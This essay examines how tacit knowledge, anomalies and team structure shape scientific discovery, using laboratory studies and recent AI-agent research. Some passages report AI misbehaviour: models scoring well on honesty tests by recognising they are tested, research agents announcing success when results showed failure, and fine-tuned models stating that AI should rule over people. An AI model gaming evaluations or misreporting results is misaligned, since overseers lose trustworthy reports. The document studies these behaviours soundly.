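Even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory gave visitors equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group of visitors found the electrodes impossible to make. A second British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

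Competition explains part of the difficulty. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Early papers served mainly to establish who had been first. Collins's evidence therefore doesn't separate what scientists chose not to write down from what they couldn't, so it doesn't show how much a fuller paper would have helped. A later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. One American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

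### Measuring how long a crystal rings

In a later case, the experts were willing to teach. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly a material's vibrations die away, and physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. But until 1999 no other laboratory had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University learned to make the measurement.

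The physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and time the decay. Friction at the thread or the clamp drains energy and lowers the measured Q. In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group learned to use fine silk thread instead of piano wire, to keep the loop very short, and to pump out less air on trial runs, which halved the waiting time. They also learned to grease the thread, sometimes by running it behind an ear. Some people's grease worked better than others', so the laboratory notebook has entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread". The Glasgow group used to accept a Q once it had come up several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days.

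The Moscow team had already published some of this in a book. They wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a diagram with a very short loop. But readers could not tell how much fat to use and could easily mistake the short loop for a simplification in the drawing.

Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, but measured a Q no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him. When he visited again in June 1999, they measured a Q of over 100 million, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford without Russian help. An Australian group reported its own replication in July 1999, so learning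 in person may have been the quickest way to get the result, but not the only one.

The leader of the Glasgow group trusted Checkhov partly because he had watched him correctly predict which changes would make the reading worse. People could collect the same kind of evidence about a research agent by having it predict the effect of each change before making it. The physicists also had a reason to persist that alignment researchers often lack. Collins points out that mistakes in this experiment tend to lower the reading, so a high reading is hard to get by accident. But a model can get a high honesty score by recognising that it is being tested, so a team that still trusts a colleague's high score after failing to reproduce it may be trusting an error.

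Collins recommended that papers state how many attempts a result took the first time and how many it takes now. Agents could report this with almost no effort because their software can record every run. For a benchmark gain, readers would also know whether it was the best of five attempts or of five thousand.

### Unwritten knowledge and knowledge that resists writing

Collins sorted what scientists pick up from personal contact into five kinds. The examples from alignment research in the last column are hypothetical.

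| Kind of knowledge | In the sapphire work | Possible counterpart in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: people keep it back, or journals have no room for it | How much air to pump out on a trial run | How a developer filters its training data |
| Mismatched salience: the expert does not realise that others need telling | The very short loop | The exact wording of a test's instructions |
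| Ostensive: someone has to point or demonstrate | How much grease is enough | What an evasive answer looks like |
| Unrecognised: the expert does it without knowing that it matters | The choice of thread, in part | A habit of rerunning results that look too good |
| Uncognised: people can do it but cannot say how | None, because both groups already shared the language of science | Sensing that an argument about a stronger model is weak |

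Scientists can often put the first four kinds into words, or at least demonstrate them, once they notice them. Collins left open whether anyone could do the same for the fifth. He later argued that the real obstacle for machines is judgement rather than bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. In his view, this judgement comes from living among people whose standards depend on context. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that his evidence shows only people interacting, not that a group possesses knowledge collectively. If that is right, an agent that worked with researchers for long enough might pick up what they know.

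Much of the skill in a typical alignment experiment seems possible to write down, even where nobody has done so. The work happens on computers, so a second agent with the same code, data and settings can repeat most of what the first one did. Knowing when a training run looks wrong is harder to write down. Researchers can describe some of the signs, such as a score that jumps suddenly or a comparison model whose results change when nobody has altered it. They may recognise others without being able to describe them, but an agent could still learn those from a large collection of past runs labelled with how each turned out.

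This works because researchers can usually tell eventually that a run was bad. Nobody has a set of past judgements about AI systems far more capable than people, labelled as right or wrong. This lack of feedback is the main obstacle to teaching agents that judgement, followed by experts' difficulty in explaining their own. It is also a reason to doubt how much of this skill human experts have.

### How doubts drop out of the written record

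From October 1975 to August 1977, the French scholar Bruno Latour observed a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California that studied hormones and the brain. He and the sociologist Steve Woolgar published the results in 1979 as *Laboratory Life*. *Forty Years after Laboratory Life* (Havstad, 2020) reproduces their diagram of the laboratory, in which animals, chemicals, energy, mail and phone calls go in and only articles come out.

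Latour and Woolgar tracked how scientists change the way they state a claim as they come to accept it. A claim starts as a conjecture. While scientists are arguing about it, they mention who found it, by what method and how sure they are. Once they accept the claim, they leave these details out, and eventually they take it for granted without stating it. An alignment researcher might first write that a penalty seemed to lower the deception score in one run on a small model. Later papers might say that one group found the penalty to reduce deception, and even later papers might simply say that the penalty reduces deception. Someone who reads only the last version cannot tell how little evidence the claim began with.

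Interviews may not recover what has been lost, since Dunbar found that scientists forget their own steps. Papers can also make the work look more orderly than it was. Peterson (2016) spent 16 months in three laboratories that run experiments on infants and toddlers. He describes how psychologists got statistically significant results from subjects they could not control, in a profession that values rigorous methods.

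A model that learned science mainly from papers would therefore have learned many conclusions but much less about how people reached them. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes a related argument about conversation. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard detectors could not work. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all recognised it as fringe science and did not pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, for example, and the style put them off. An agent could look up some of these signs, but Collins and Thorne argue that specialists learn others by talking to each other for years, and that language models cannot or do not currently have access to those conversations.

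They expect machines to do better in fields where everyone agrees on assumptions and procedures. Their example is molecular biology, where they think progress depends on time and resources, not creativity. The molecular biologists Dunbar studied don't fit this description well, since their predictions failed about half the time.

Collins and Thorne also discuss an altered version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle. ChatGPT got it wrong in 2023, but models got it right about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had since written about the puzzle, or to corrections made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. When they invented a new version, the models' answers were again very different from people's, and they predict that models will soon match people on that one too. But someone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same,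 so only a puzzle that its inventors keep secret could show which explanation is right.

The argument about papers is weaker for models that learn from other material. Public code repositories often preserve the faulty version of a program, the complaint about it and the correction. Alignment researchers also conduct many of their disputes in writing, as Clymer and Yudkowsky did, although developers' internal discussions stay private. Logs of research assistants at work could supply much of what these sources leave out, including the dead ends. Collins himself accepts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that models could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet.

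Agents can also learn by trial and error, as the Moscow physicists did when they found out which silk to use. An agent that keeps retrying a failed experiment runs into the obstacles that the paper left out. If developers reward the successful attempts, the model may acquire skills that nobody has described. This training needs a result that someone can score, so it is better suited to getting experiments to work than to deciding what they mean.

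*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports a small test in which agents built on 2025 models tried to take four machine-learning ideas from conception to publication, and three of the attempts failed. In one case the agents went on testing a hypothesis although the baseline, the standard method used for comparison, was performing 95 per cent below its published level. The developers describe this as missing tacit knowledge, and they list records of failed attempts among the data that models still lack. But the rule the agents broke can be stated in a sentence. Some other failures did not come from missing knowledge. For example, the agents announced success when the results plainly showed failure, which the developers attribute to training that rewards agreeable answers. Newer models may no longer make some of these mistakes.

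The one project that succeeded did so by following up a disappointing result. The agents had tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by looking for inconsistent answers. The method failed, and the agents found that this was because well-aligned models refuse in almost the same words every time, which the method counted as a sign that nothing was wrong. People chose the idea, steered the agents with prompts and toned down the claims, so the agents deserve only part of the credit.

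### Thinking with models

Bioengineers often learn about the body by building something that behaves like part of it. *The Cognitive-Cultural Systems of the Research Laboratory* (Nersessian, 2006) describes a laboratory that hoped to grow artificial blood vessels. Nersessian and her colleagues had been studying the laboratory as part of a project that was then four years old. The laboratory's members had built a "flow loop", a device that exposes living cells to forces like those of blood in an artery. They used it to work out how real vessels would respond, so part of their reasoning depended on what the device did.

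*How Do Scientists Think?* (Nersessian, 2024), which draws on about five years of data from each of four laboratories, gives a fuller example. Researchers in one laboratory grew some 40,000 rat neurons on a grid of 64 electrodes and tried to get the network to learn. Bursts of spontaneous electrical activity kept crossing the dish. The researchers took these for noise, and one of them spent a frustrating year looking for a stimulation pattern that would suppress the bursts. She found one, but the quiet network still did not learn.

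Meanwhile, a colleague had built a computer simulation of the dish. The laboratory's usual display showed a separate trace for each electrode, but his showed activity spreading through the network. He noticed that a few types of burst kept recurring. After he showed the others films of these bursts, they began to treat them as signals they could use. With much more work on both the simulation and the living cells, they got the network to learn.

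A research agent could build such a simulation and run it far more often than a student could, but its assignment might give it no reason to. Suppressing the bursts was a clearly defined task, and anyone could see that the researcher had succeeded because the dish had gone quiet. An agent optimising for that measure would have stopped there, no nearer to the laboratory's real aim. Alignment researchers who experiment on small models also have to decide whether an odd behaviour is noise. However, this is one success chosen from many projects, so we can't infer from it how often "noise" turns out to be worth a second look.

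### Who doubts whom

The student built his simulation even though the laboratory had avoided such models because of the director's past experience with them. Directors strongly influence what other people think is worth trying. In *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism*, Owen-Smith (2001) examined how they exert this influence, after spending 11 months in 1996 and 1997 in a neuroscience laboratory that studied a moth's sense of smell. Its researchers came from nine disciplines, so the director, whom Owen-Smith calls Jim, could not know enough to check everyone's work, and repeating the experiments would have taken too long. Jim relied instead on regular morning meetings where people presented their findings and had to defend them.

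Owen-Smith ranked the scientists by how much control they had over their own work and how much the laboratory needed their position. He counted 249 exchanges in which someone criticised a scientific claim or tried to direct the work behind it. The criticism or attempt at direction came from the higher-ranked scientist in 162 of them and from the lower-ranked one in 39. The other 48 were between people of the same rank.

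Two conversations about a dye for tracing neurons show how rank could affect a technical decision. Jim suggested that Frank, his second in command, go back to an older dye whose properties everyone knew. Frank replied that the older dye was slow and that other people had used the newer one, and Jim dropped the subject. Some weeks later Caitlin, a graduate student, argued that the newer dye saved days. Jim kept pressing her, and she soon switched to the older one.

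Owen-Smith concludes that scientists judged work more by what they expected of the person than by the work itself. The counts alone cannot show this because they include no independent measure of quality, and junior scientists may have made more mistakes. Jim also presented no experiments of his own for others to criticise. The conversations about the dye are better evidence because the method was the same, though Jim said that the two dyes answered different questions.

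This complicates Dunbar's finding that criticism changes conclusions. If most criticism goes from senior to junior people, senior people's mistakes get the least scrutiny. Agents might do better here, since a reviewing agent can judge a result without knowing who produced it. But Jim also controlled the work less visibly. He gave few orders, and people learned from his questions which problems and methods deserved attention. Owen-Smith argues that in the extreme case, people under this sort of control stop thinking of alternatives. Agents receive comparable guidance from their training and instructions before they start. At least one member of the moth laboratory, a postdoc with his own fellowship, could ignore Jim's priorities and chose his own topic. A developer would have to deliberately create that independence among its agents.

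### How far to trust the observers

Each of these studies covers only a few places. Owen-Smith acknowledges that he cannot say how typical the muffin meetings were without a second laboratory to compare, although the scientists thought them normal. Havstad addressed this problem by repeating Latour and Woolgar's study in a gene-expression laboratory, which she observed for about two years, more than three decades after Latour's visit. She reports "a remarkable degree of replicability". But her laboratory, like Latour's, was a prestigious one at the Salk Institute, so the result is better evidence about similar biology laboratories than about science in general.

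Observers also choose what to notice and what to call it. Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote his paper on the laser, and added the term after a referee suggested it. Another observer might have described the same events as a case of secrecy. Researchers can limit this problem by comparing several kinds of evidence, as Nersessian did with interviews, emails, drafts and whiteboards.

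*Science as Culture* argues that working scientists take almost no part in sociological research about them and become "laboratory specimens". It attributes this to relativism, the policy of explaining scientists' beliefs without assuming that any of them are true. This criticism applies less to some of this work than to the field as a whole. Members of the Moscow group read and commented on Collins's sapphire paper. Nersessian trained as a physicist and began her laboratory studies when biomedical engineers asked for help designing a course.

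The most heated dispute has been over constructivism, the view that scientists make facts through negotiation. Latour and Woolgar deliberately avoided assuming that the laboratory's facts were true, and many readers took them to mean that such facts are not real. The subtitle of the first edition of *Laboratory Life* was *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*, and they dropped "Social" in 1986. Other scholars have accepted parts of the book and rejected the rest. Latour and Woolgar's account of how claims lose their qualifications doesn't depend on constructivism, because scientists may stop hedging a claim when experiments keep confirming it.

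Researchers can settle less by negotiation when a test can soon show that they are wrong. Collins chose to study a laser partly because anyone could see whether it worked, and agreement would not have made a faulty one fire. A group that writes an overall safety assessment has no such quick test, so its members could talk one another into a mistake more easily than the laser builders could.

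## Case histories of discoveries by people and by AI

Dunbar was lucky to be recording when a discovery happened. Usually someone has to reconstruct the event afterwards from notebooks, publications and interviews.

### Two scientists and the same rabbits

Around 1950 two American medical researchers, Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner, separately injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme from papaya that breaks down protein, and saw the animals' ears droop. Thomas eventually explained why, but Kellner did not. The sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox interviewed both men for *The Case of the Floppy-Eared Rabbits* (1958).

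Thomas reported in *Reversible Collapse of Rabbit Ears* (1956) that less than 5 milligrams of the active substance made both ears of a one-kilogram rabbit collapse completely within 24 hours. After three or four days the ears began to recover. Both men were curious enough to look at slices of ear under a microscope, but at first neither saw anything wrong. Both thought cartilage, the tissue that keeps the ears stiff, was inactive and rather dull.

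Kellner's research on how papain damages heart muscle was going well. He also followed up a different surprise, a defect in the rabbits' blood clotting. He kept using the drooping ears, but only to test whether a batch of papain was strong enough. Thomas put the ears aside too, because he was making progress on another problem and had used all the rabbits he could afford.

Some years later Thomas wanted to show medical students what experimental research was like, so he went back to the ears. This time he compared slices from injected rabbits with slices from untreated ones. The injected ears had lost much of their matrix, the material between the cartilage cells. The papain had left no wound or dead tissue, so a slice looked normal until he saw it next to an untreated one. He then found the same change in cartilage throughout the body, including the joints and windpipe.

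Both men noticed the anomaly, but only Thomas made the key comparison, and he too had failed to make it the first time. Kellner's choice was reasonable given his aims. But once the ears had become a routine test, nobody in his laboratory had much reason to wonder about them. Research agents could fall into the same habit. If models always became oddly terse after successful honesty training, an agent might use terse answers as a quick sign that the training had worked, and never investigate why the answers had become terse.

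### A program that followed surprises

Three decades after Barber and Fox, Kulkarni and Simon wrote a program that would set aside its current work to investigate a surprise like the drooping ears. *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988) describes the program, which they based on the historian Frederic Holmes's detailed study of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the liver makes urea. Holmes had used Krebs's laboratory notebooks. Krebs had been testing one substance after another on slices of liver when he found that ornithine, an amino acid, produced far more urea with ammonia than he expected. A small amount was enough, which suggested that the liver was regenerating the ornithine and using it again. In 1932 he published the cycle of reactions that does this.

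The program, KEKADA, treats a surprise as a reason to change course. Kulkarni and Simon's *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990) sets out the procedure:

1. Take a surprising result and generate hypotheses about it.
2. Choose one hypothesis and propose experiments to test it.
3. Before each experiment, set an expected result. For a quantity, this is a range with a lower limit L and an upper limit U, such as 2 to 10 units of urea.
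4. Obtain the actual result, r, from the user.
5. If L ≤ r ≤ U, adjust the confidence in the hypothesis and carry on.
6. If r falls outside the range, abandon the current line of work and return to step 1 with the new surprise.

For the first two steps, KEKADA can try to make the effect larger, check whether similar substances also produce it, remove ingredients one at a time, or look for a link with an earlier anomaly. Of its 43 rules of thumb, 28 do not depend on any particular science.

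In one run, Kulkarni and Simon gave KEKADA the surprising fact that kidney tissue produces ammonia from ornithine. The program first tried to magnify the effect and failed. It then tested other amino acids and found that they produced ammonia too. These were the main steps:

| Experiment in kidney tissue | Expected result | Actual result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornithine | None (the starting surprise) | Ammonia | Test other amino acids |
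| Glutamic acid | About as much keto acid as from other amino acids | Less keto acid | Add arsenite to block a possible side reaction |
| Glutamic acid with arsenite | No change in ammonia | More ammonia | Test whether a side reaction uses up ammonia |
| Glutamic acid with ammonia | Ammonia reacts | Glutamine | None (the discovery) |

Krebs had made the same discovery in 1933, when nobody knew that glutamine had any part in the body's chemistry. The arsenite experiment was the turning point. It was meant to investigate the keto acid, but KEKADA had also made a prediction about the ammonia, and that prediction failed. A program that checked only the keto acid would have recorded a success and not investigated further.

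People still supplied the first surprise, the background chemistry and the result of every experiment. Kulkarni and Simon had also built the program from Krebs's methods, so its success on his problems is weak evidence that it would discover anything new. The program also rediscovered the structure of alcohol and the link between magnetism and electric current, which is somewhat better evidence. But Kulkarni and Simon concluded that it would not make a good experimental scientist, partly because real scientists used many more strategies.

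KEKADA's rule has no step for checking whether the measurement is wrong, and the program does not return to what it was doing before. In three of Dunbar's laboratories, about half of the predictions failed, and the scientists initially blamed the method for most of the failures. If each prediction had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, KEKADA would get through five experiments without interruption only about 3 per cent of the time. It would spend much of the rest investigating errors such as wrong incubation temperatures. These limitations caused little trouble on the historical problems, presumably because the users entered results that chemists already trusted.

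### Two accidents in machine learning

A well-known discovery in alignment research was also something the researchers had not planned to measure. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had been training language models to write code with undisclosed security holes, to find out whether a model could describe a habit that nobody had described to it. By their own account, they discovered by accident that the models also gave hostile or dangerous answers, such as that AI should rule over people, to questions unrelated to code. They published the finding in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

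The group then had to find out what in the training had caused the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the group trained on secure code, or when the examples contained insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The second comparison ruled out insecure code alone as the cause, because only the reason for writing the code had changed.

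An agent rewarded on the original project's score would probably not have pursued this. The score would have measured how accurately models described their coding habits, and an agent could have raised it without asking about anything else. If it had seen the hostile answers, it might have filtered them out as off-topic. But an agent told to report anything odd could have put thousands of unrelated questions to every model overnight, and perhaps found the problem sooner than people did. Researchers could test both guesses by giving the original project to agents built on a model whose training data ended before February 2025, since newer models' training data includes accounts of the discovery.

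Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI discovered grokking, a delayed jump in a model's ability to handle new problems, when they accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. They were training small models to do arithmetic, and models that had seemed only to memorise their training examples started to answer new ones correctly. In one experiment published in 2022, a model got almost all its training problems right within a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on problems it had not seen. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have since used grokking as a test case, because they can compare a network before and after it finds the general method.

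In this case the surprise raised accuracy on new problems, so an agent rewarded for that accuracy would have had every reason to pursue it. But the agent might never have seen the surprise, because an efficient agent would probably have saved computing time in a common way, by stopping training when accuracy on new problems stopped improving.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved in 88 hours that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

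A surprise changed the course of this work too, but people decided to follow it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and on some easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours, which the staff had not expected. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from, in effect applying KEKADA's rule of abandoning other goals when an unexpected result comes in. Later they collected useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

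The main idea behind the proof was several years old. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into one that blows up. The outside force they needed was too irregular for the prize's terms, so someone still had to find a smooth one. Most of their colleagues were working on computer-assisted methods instead. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that experts usually left the force out of the equations, assuming it made no difference to whether a fluid could blow up. They had overlooked the force much as Thomas and Kellner had overlooked cartilage.

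Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had started on this approach about a year earlier with the help of several AI models. In August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force. Buckmaster alleges that rumours of this work led OpenAI to focus on the same method. He also asked whether his private prompts to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have been used to train the model.

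OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort and that the pair reached the forced Euler result first, but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its published account, OpenAI called it unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that its agents had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though Scientific American reported that the agents' Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

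The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour may have helped more than any detail of the method, because it was a sign that the prize problems could now be solved. People supplied the question and the older idea and decided where to direct the agents, which then produced the proof, including the smooth force that had been missing.

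Proving a theorem is a well-defined task. OpenAI's agents spent another 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. They also have to decide whether it was the right question. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reported that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole, since many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force. If an agent found a loophole in a deception benchmark, alignment researchers would have no such precise statement of what they had wanted to prove.

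### An enzyme system with no known function

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported a biological finding that no computer could check in this way. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave the agents "only high-level direction". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

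One report described a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. The layout resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. An agent called the DNA "spectacular" and wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". This is evidence that agents can pick out something odd by their own judgement. But their assignment was to look for interesting systems, so they did not have to neglect another goal to do it. The repeats also contradicted nobody's prediction, so Dunbar would have classed the result as exploratory, not unexpected.

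Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during a viral infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, mentions a biologist's widely shared post arguing that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery lies in working out its function. CRISPR's history supports this, since researchers reported its unusual repeats in 1987 but did not turn the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012.

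The dispute over credit concerns the easy part of the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied these systems for a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept unpublished drafts in a private Claude account, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction guided the search more than the company suggests. Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that Anthropic's scientific paper has six authors, four of them senior molecular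 biologists.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute until they can compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's. If he is right, the agents were not the first to see the pattern, but they did pick out one that a specialist had also thought worth studying. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries, and Mestre has said he will stop using Claude. If others do the same, agents will see less of the unfinished work and informal judgement that published papers leave out.

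### Anomalies without histories

People write case histories about anomalies that led to something. Suppose that scientists meet 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 would lead to something important, and that they follow up 200, including 8 of the 10. A historian who studies the 8 discoveries will find that someone followed up the anomaly every time. But a scientist deciding whether to drop today's work for an odd result needs to know how often following one up leads to something important, which in this example is 8 times in 200, or 4 per cent. The historian will also never hear of the 2 important anomalies that everyone ignored.

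We know that Kellner missed the discovery only because Thomas made it. Otherwise the drooping ears would have remained a test of papain's strength, and Barber and Fox would have had no reason to interview anyone. *Revisiting the floppy-eared-rabbit serendipity circumstance* (Nguyen and Khuc, 2022) uses the case to validate a general theory of serendipity, but one famous success can only illustrate such a theory. Testing it would require a list of anomalies made before anyone knew which ones mattered.

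Hindsight also changes how people remember what they were thinking. Thomas told his story after he knew the answer was in the cartilage, and one of Dunbar's scientists forgot within a week that colleagues had supplied parts of his argument. To guard against this, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers, before releasing their results, to rate how surprising a long list of possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real ones very surprising, so nobody could plausibly say afterwards that emergent misalignment had been obvious.

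AI companies' announcements have the same bias towards success. OpenAI's agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted, including 2.7 million on Navier–Stokes. Some of the remaining 2.2 million went into the Euler proof, but there is no comparable history of the attempts on the other prize problems. But agents do leave records of what they passed over. Anthropic's agents set aside about 3,480 of their 3,500 candidate systems, and biologists could examine a random sample of those set aside to estimate how many promising ones the agents missed. Alignment researchers could do the same with odd results in their agents' logs, if the agents recorded more than the score they were trying to raise.

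## What publication records and surveys of scientists show

Publication databases include the ordinary papers that historians wouldn't choose for case histories. Researchers can use them to compare millions of projects, but only on what the databases record, such as each paper's authors, subject and references, and the later work that cites it. Surveys can show what scientists think of an idea before anyone has tested it. Researchers have used both to study what reduces variety and dissent in science, and whether AI is already doing so.

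### Small teams and large ones

Developers can put five agents on a problem or 10,000, so it would help to know whether large human teams do a different kind of research from small ones. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It separates work that opens a new direction from work that extends an existing one, using an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who observed the moth laboratory, had designed for patents. A paper counts as displacing the sources it built on if later papers cite it without citing them, and as developing those sources if later papers cite both.

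disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A paper's index is (A − B) / (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 (purely developing) to 1 (purely disruptive). If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references, the index is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2.

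Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software as teams grew from one person to 50. The most disruptive 5 per cent of papers included 8.6 per cent of those with one author and 1.4 per cent of those with ten. Ten-person teams wrote highly cited papers more often than solo authors, but these papers mostly developed ideas that were already prominent.

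Scientists in small teams might differ from those in large teams, or choose different subjects. In an earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), the researchers compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes, and nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained. They suggest that large teams avoid risks because they need steady success to keep their funding.

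However, the index depends heavily on the citation records. The table shows what would happen to the example paper if they changed.

| Records for the same paper | A | B | C | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Its authors cite one more well-known work | 15 | 25 | 160 | −0.05 |
| The database lacks its reference list | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, 15 of the 30 papers also cite the added work, and so do 100 papers that the index had not counted before. The example paper's contribution is the same in all three rows. Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades, which makes scores from different periods hard to compare.

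Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this explains most of the original finding, because larger teams cite more references. Using data on about 47 million papers, they first reproduced the decline in disruption with team size. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size instead. They also devised a new index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. Its mean rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. As a check, they compared papers that had won Nobel prizes with ordinary ones. The new index ranks a randomly chosen prizewinner above a randomly chosen ordinary paper about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the old index.

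Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They point out that the new index makes it hard for a famous paper to score as anything but disruptive. If 1,000 papers cite it and only 100 cite one of its references, its score against that reference cannot fall below 0.8, even if all 100 cite both. Most papers have many such obscure references, so this can change a paper's overall score substantially. For example, a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium, which extended another group's work with rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. This effect also weakens the Nobel test, since prizewinning papers attract many citations. It may partly explain the advantage of large teams, whose papers also attract many citations.

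Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, drawn from 9.4 million journal articles. Teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developing work, meaning papers in the bottom 5 per cent on the old index. This comparison doesn't show that single authors produce more of the highly disruptive work, which was the more striking half of the original claim. That half is still disputed, so it isn't a sound basis for choosing the size of a team of agents.

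Wu and colleagues also found, without relying on the index, that small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. Agents can read a neglected paper from 1985 as easily as last week's most popular one, so a developer could assign some of them to old work. It is less clear whether 10,000 copies of one model resemble a large team or a single prolific author.

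Distance between colleagues may matter as well as their number. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents, and found that teams spread over several places made breakthroughs less often than teams in one place. Remote colleagues tended to work together on technical tasks such as analysing data, and were less likely to think up the research together. This study also measured breakthroughs with the disruption index, so some of the same doubts apply. Agents can share files instantly wherever they run, but that may not replace the tacit knowledge that Lin, Frey and Wu think remote teams lose.

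None of these records shows who noticed what. A database entry for the discovery that Dunbar recorded would list the authors and references, but not the laboratory head's second question or the surprises the group dropped.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Scientists who use AI tend to have more successful careers, but their fields may become narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. The AI users published about three times as many papers, received almost five times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the study placed papers on a map with similar subjects close together. Research that used AI covered about 4.6 per cent less of the map than research that did not.

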